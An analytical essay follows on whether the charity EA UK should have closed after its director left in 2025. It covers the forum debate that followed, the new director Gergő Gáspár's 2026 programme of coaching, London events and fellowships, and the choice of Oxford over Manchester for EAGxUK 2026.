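On 11 June 2025 EA UK's board advertised for a new director because the current one was leaving. The next day Nash, who had worked for the organisation since its London days, wrote on the EA Forum that it should close, and invited readers to change his mind. He thought it would probably close unless a candidate proposed a compelling strategy, although it had enough money for about nine more months.

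The board described the same situation more cheerfully. *EA UK is hiring a new director* presents the nine months as time to develop and try out a plan in a country with the world's second-largest EA community. The board wanted the new director to write the strategy and, at least at first, to carry it out alone.

### Nash's case for closing, and the replies

Nash argued that EA in Britain had done so well that a national or city group had few easy gains left. CEA ran the big annual conference, EA Global London, and summits for students. At least three shared offices had room for more than 100 people between them. Arcadia and CEA looked after student groups. Ambitious Impact, which trains people to start charities, helped start new organisations, and CEA and the organisations concerned handled most of the press work. Nash claimed no particular credit for EA UK and did not think the work was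 finished. But a new director would have to know all of this well and find a gap that nobody else was likely to fill.

He was plainly right about conferences. EA Global London had taken place the weekend before his post, and *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* puts attendance at 1,596, the most in the series' history. An organisation with one employee had no reason to run a competing conference.

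But most of Nash's examples were in London. Someone in Leeds might travel to a conference once a year but could not use a desk in London every week, and Arcadia worked only with London's students. His list is a good argument for closing EA London but a weaker one for closing a national organisation. It also leaves out the one-to-ones and the newsletter, which the trustees estimated took nearly half the staff's time.

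JD Bauman thought a first one-to-one was especially valuable for people who had not come through a university group and had perhaps just read about the movement online. He thought EA UK might well be worth a budget of "100k" (he gave no currency) even if it were only one gifted organiser who held a few hundred of these conversations a year and made useful introductions. EA UK came fairly close to this in 2023–24, when it held 426 one-to-ones and spent about £109,000 on its own work. But Bauman did not know how many of the conversations were with newcomers, and the trustees' total does not count newcomers separately.

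Patrick Gruban, drawing on his experience at EA Germany, replied that an international organisation could hold these remote conversations just as well, with one director, one contacts database and one training course for advisers in several countries. He imagined an EA Europe that might hire a team to run a conference in the north of England and pay an Italian speaker to advise people in Italy. He suspected that some national groups continued mainly because they already existed, and he was keenest on those that could reach a narrow, well-chosen audience.

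EA Germany had expressed a similar doubt in its strategy for 2025. It was unsure how to add much as a national group with scattered members, and thought that working in one country limited the scale of most of its programmes. In response, it chose to run some of them jointly across borders, which it expected to save work overall despite the extra coordination.

Gruban's argument about the calls is hard to answer, and it is stronger for Britain than for Italy because English-speaking advisers are easy to find. An adviser in Berlin would probably know less about applying to the civil service or whom to meet in Bristol, but a European organisation could employ someone in Britain who knew these things. Bauman had made a good case for paying an adviser, but had not shown that the adviser had to work for a British organisation.

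Nick Laing asked how likely decline was if nobody replaced the director, and how much a director helped the other organisations work together. The next few months provided some evidence. Reletter's listing for the *EA UK Newsletter*, from around the start of 2026, shows no issue after June 2025. EA UK's online events page was also dormant until the new director revived it in March. Yet he found that other people were organising plenty in London. EA UK's own services had lapsed with no obvious collapse in the activity around them. Seven months is a short time, however, and nobody would have noticed any newcomers who looked for a way in, found an old newsletter and gave up.

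Laing also wondered, half joking, whether EA UK should hire a "Queen of the North" if the north had untapped potential. Sarah Tyers, who was about to move to Britain, asked much the same about Manchester, Glasgow, Birmingham and Belfast. There was some sign of activity in the north by April 2025, when the EA UK (2025) newsletter led with EA North, a one-day summit in Sheffield, and listed a monthly meetup there and a Peak District hike with EA Manchester. So at least two northern cities had groups of some kind only eight months after the last update to Nash's guide, which had described such groups as few and slow to catch on.

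In *Regional EA groups should incubate more* (2026), an organiser at EA Switzerland argues against putting much into cities like these. The organiser's reasons are that local groups thrive under a good organiser and go quiet when that person leaves, and that the most committed members eventually move to a hub anyway. EA Switzerland therefore concentrates on Zurich and spends little on Basel or Bern. In Britain, the same approach would mean leaving Manchester to its volunteers. The comparison is not exact, since Greater Manchester has nearly three million people and Basel has fewer than 200,000, but a large population doesn't make a hub by itself. Zurich has a shared office and people already working on EA projects.

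The same organiser gave a better argument for national groups, which is that if they don't work out what their region lacks, probably nobody will. A commenter called Kestrel had already made a similar point in reply to Nash. Nash wanted a director who understood what existed in Britain and what was missing. Kestrel thought this was exactly why someone should be paid to build the community in the UK, but was unsure whether EA UK's director was that person.

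This argument comes closest to justifying a national body. CEA works worldwide, Arcadia worked with London's students, and a volunteer in Sheffield is busy enough with their own city. A European organisation could study Britain, but it would have dozens of other countries to consider. Laing's question about the north is also relevant, because somebody has to judge whether a northern organiser is worth a salary before anybody will pay one. The argument supports having someone do that job, but it would be a poor reason to keep EA UK going if its director spent the week on calls and London socials.

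EA UK received donations worth roughly 30% of its costs without trying to raise any, and Kestrel's other suggestion was to hire someone for as many hours as that would cover. If most of the cost was one full-time salary, 30% would buy about a day and a half a week, half of what Nash was working in 2018. That might keep a newsletter and a few calls going, but it would leave little time to find out what was missing in Glasgow. Kestrel also asked that, if EA UK did close, it leave things in a state that volunteers could pick up. Both are sensible low-cost ways to keep a small charity running, whatever area it serves.

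### A new director and his strategy

Gergő Gáspár took over in January 2026. EA UK announced his appointment on 12 February and described a career spent mostly in Hungary, where he had started a university group that grew into a city group and then a national one, EA Hungary. He had also founded AI Safety Hungary, worked part-time for two years as a director of a European AI safety network and helped to start a marketing agency. He knew a great deal about building groups, but he had only recently moved to London and presumably knew much less about the British organisations that Nash thought a new director must understand.

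Gáspár had published his general approach two weeks earlier in *The Three Pillars*, under his forum name (gergo, 2026). He advised local and national groups to base their work on courses, personal support and networking. Courses bring in new people, and he estimated that 1–5% of them eventually work in effective altruism or AI safety. He wrote that organisers should then talk individually to the keenest and most talented, check in with them every few months, and introduce them to others with similar goals.

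He advised against introductory talks, most retreats, and career calls with strangers recruited through advertising, since few of them go on to take a course. He made an exception for people who get in touch themselves, because writing to an organisation out of the blue takes some commitment. On this view, Bauman's few hundred first conversations would be worth having mainly if the newcomers contacted EA UK themselves.

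The advice would be as useful to a group in Budapest as to one in Britain, so it does not show whether Britain needs a national organisation. The board said vaguely that Gáspár would concentrate on strengthening EA UK and the organisations around it. In April he was still experimenting, and said his account of EA UK's work was not a strategy document. If the board required a compelling strategy before hiring anyone, as Nash wanted, it did not publish one. It seems to have chosen an experienced organiser and left him to work out the plan, as its advertisement had proposed.

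### What EA UK offered in 2026

In that April account, EA UK described itself as a contact point for people across the country. Gáspár gave advice on careers and donations to people who asked for a call through the website or were referred by other organisations, such as 80,000 Hours. Some then got regular coaching, including comments on their funding applications. He thought people gained from hearing several advisers' views, and said the advisers he had consulted agreed. He also thought EA UK was well placed to introduce people locally, and that nobody else was likely to provide this kind of coaching.

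The last of these reasons would meet Nash's test if it is right, but it may be slightly overstated, because Successif already coaches experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety. Someone hoping to work on global health or animal welfare would have had fewer options. Demand was also uncertain, because Gáspár was getting only a few referrals from other organisations and wanted more.

EA UK held a meetup for newcomers in London with Impact First and planned others. Gáspár had heard that London's EA community was hard to enter without already knowing somebody. According to Impact First's *London Effective Altruism*, the organisers planned for about five to 20 people, with guests from 80,000 Hours and Successif, and discouraged anyone who had already been to five or more events from coming. Twenty-four people came. The complaint Gáspár had heard fits poorly with Nash's picture of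 a city already well supplied, since a stranger could still find it difficult to get to know anyone despite London's offices and conferences.

Gáspár also revived the dormant "EA UK" events page as "London EA Events". He changed the name because nearly all the subscribers were in London or abroad (gergo, 2026, *The London EA Events Luma page is LIVE!*). He had found many events in the city but little contact between the groups that ran them, and hoped that a shared calendar would encourage people to try other groups' events. Other hosts run most of the events listed, including a monthly social for people interested in effective giving and hackathons at an AI safety office. The new name reversed the 2022 change for this one service. It was also more accurate, since someone in Cardiff would have found little on the page to attend.

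Gáspár's strategy was for groups to build on fellowship courses, but EA UK did not yet have any. He hoped to run two kinds if he could raise enough money to pay contractors. One would introduce beginners to effective altruism, because he wanted more people to enter the movement, particularly experienced professionals. The other would help people who had already decided to change careers, because he had seen many finish an introductory course and then not know what to do next.

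Career advice and coaching were open to people anywhere in the UK, and the fellowships would be too, while the newcomer events would stay in London. Gáspár offered to talk to volunteers who wanted to run something outside London. He mentioned no budget for them, and he had little time to help, as the only other person working for EA UK was a part-time virtual assistant. In February the board had expected to make one or two hires within months, but by April the plan was to hire one more person by the end of the year.

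Gáspár anticipated the criticism that EA UK was doing too many things. He replied that most of them took no more than a few hours a week, and that a group could usefully hold a community together while other organisations specialised. That is a reasonable answer to Nash, whose list of specialists included nobody to introduce newcomers to the others. But it doesn't answer Gruban's objection. The parts of the programme that reached the whole country were mostly remote, so an organisation based elsewhere could have provided them, and the regular work that needed someone there in person was in London.

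### Oxford or Manchester?

The main exception was EAGx, a type of regional conference that local organisers run with CEA's money and support. In February 2026, CEA and EA UK were considering holding one in Britain that September. They had not chosen a city, so gergo (2026), in *Where should we hold EAGxUK 2026 (September)?*, asked possible attendees to fill in a short form within a week.

A commenter called mtths argued for Manchester as the location of a second conference. Oxford and Cambridge, mtths said, were hard to reach from almost anywhere except London and would probably cost more, while Manchester might have a free venue. mtths also thought that people who preferred Oxford or Cambridge were more likely to apply to EA Global London and be accepted, so they would gain less from another conference. mtths doubted that the form's results would be representative, because it would mostly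 reach the south of England. EA UK's newsletter had "historically mainly catered to London", so its subscribers were probably concentrated there. mtths offered to send the form round the north of England, Wales and Scotland before it closed.

The April 2025 newsletter supports much of the complaint. Below the opening item on Sheffield, it listed 13 events in London, three in Oxford and five in the rest of the country, all in or near Manchester or Sheffield. This is only one issue of the newsletter, and an editor can only list events that exist. But the reason for the imbalance would hardly matter to somebody in Newcastle deciding whether to subscribe. A month later, Gáspár remarked that the events page had few British subscribers outside London, which makes a southern bias in the responses even more likely.

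By early March, EA UK was recruiting organisers but had still not named a city. In *We're hiring organisers for EAGxUK 2026*, gergo offered £25 to £29 an hour and promised an event for hundreds of people. The *Team Lead* advertisement estimated 400 to 650 hours of work between May and September, or roughly £10,000 to £19,000 in pay for that post. Gáspár thought the expense worthwhile because large events could make better use of networking software and cost less per person helped.

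The organisers chose Oxford. *EAGxOxford 2026* gives the dates as 25–27 September, at the university's Examination Schools, and describes the conference as especially for the UK and Ireland. It gives no reason for the choice, and the results of the February survey do not seem to have been published. Oxford may have won the vote, had the right building free, or had more people available to help.

CEA's way of judging conferences may also have favoured cities with many interested people nearby. The organisers of EAGxCambridge said in their review of the 2023 conference that CEA mainly counts the new connections people make. They estimated that theirs had produced about 4,200, at around £53 each. This measure gives no extra weight to a connection made by someone from Sunderland who knows nobody else in the movement, and mtths's case for Manchester rested partly on people like that.

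In its call for applications, EAGxOxford offered limited travel support to people from the UK and Ireland. It suggested an optional donation of £95, or £30 for students and anyone short of money. Attendees generally had to book their own accommodation, so a visitor from Glasgow still had a long journey and probably two nights in Oxford to arrange.

EA UK had little other news after the spring. Gáspár was still its director in the autumn, according to his forum profile, and in August he published a post on helping newcomers find their way around the movement. The organisers do not appear to have published how many people attended in Oxford, or how many came from north of Birmingham.
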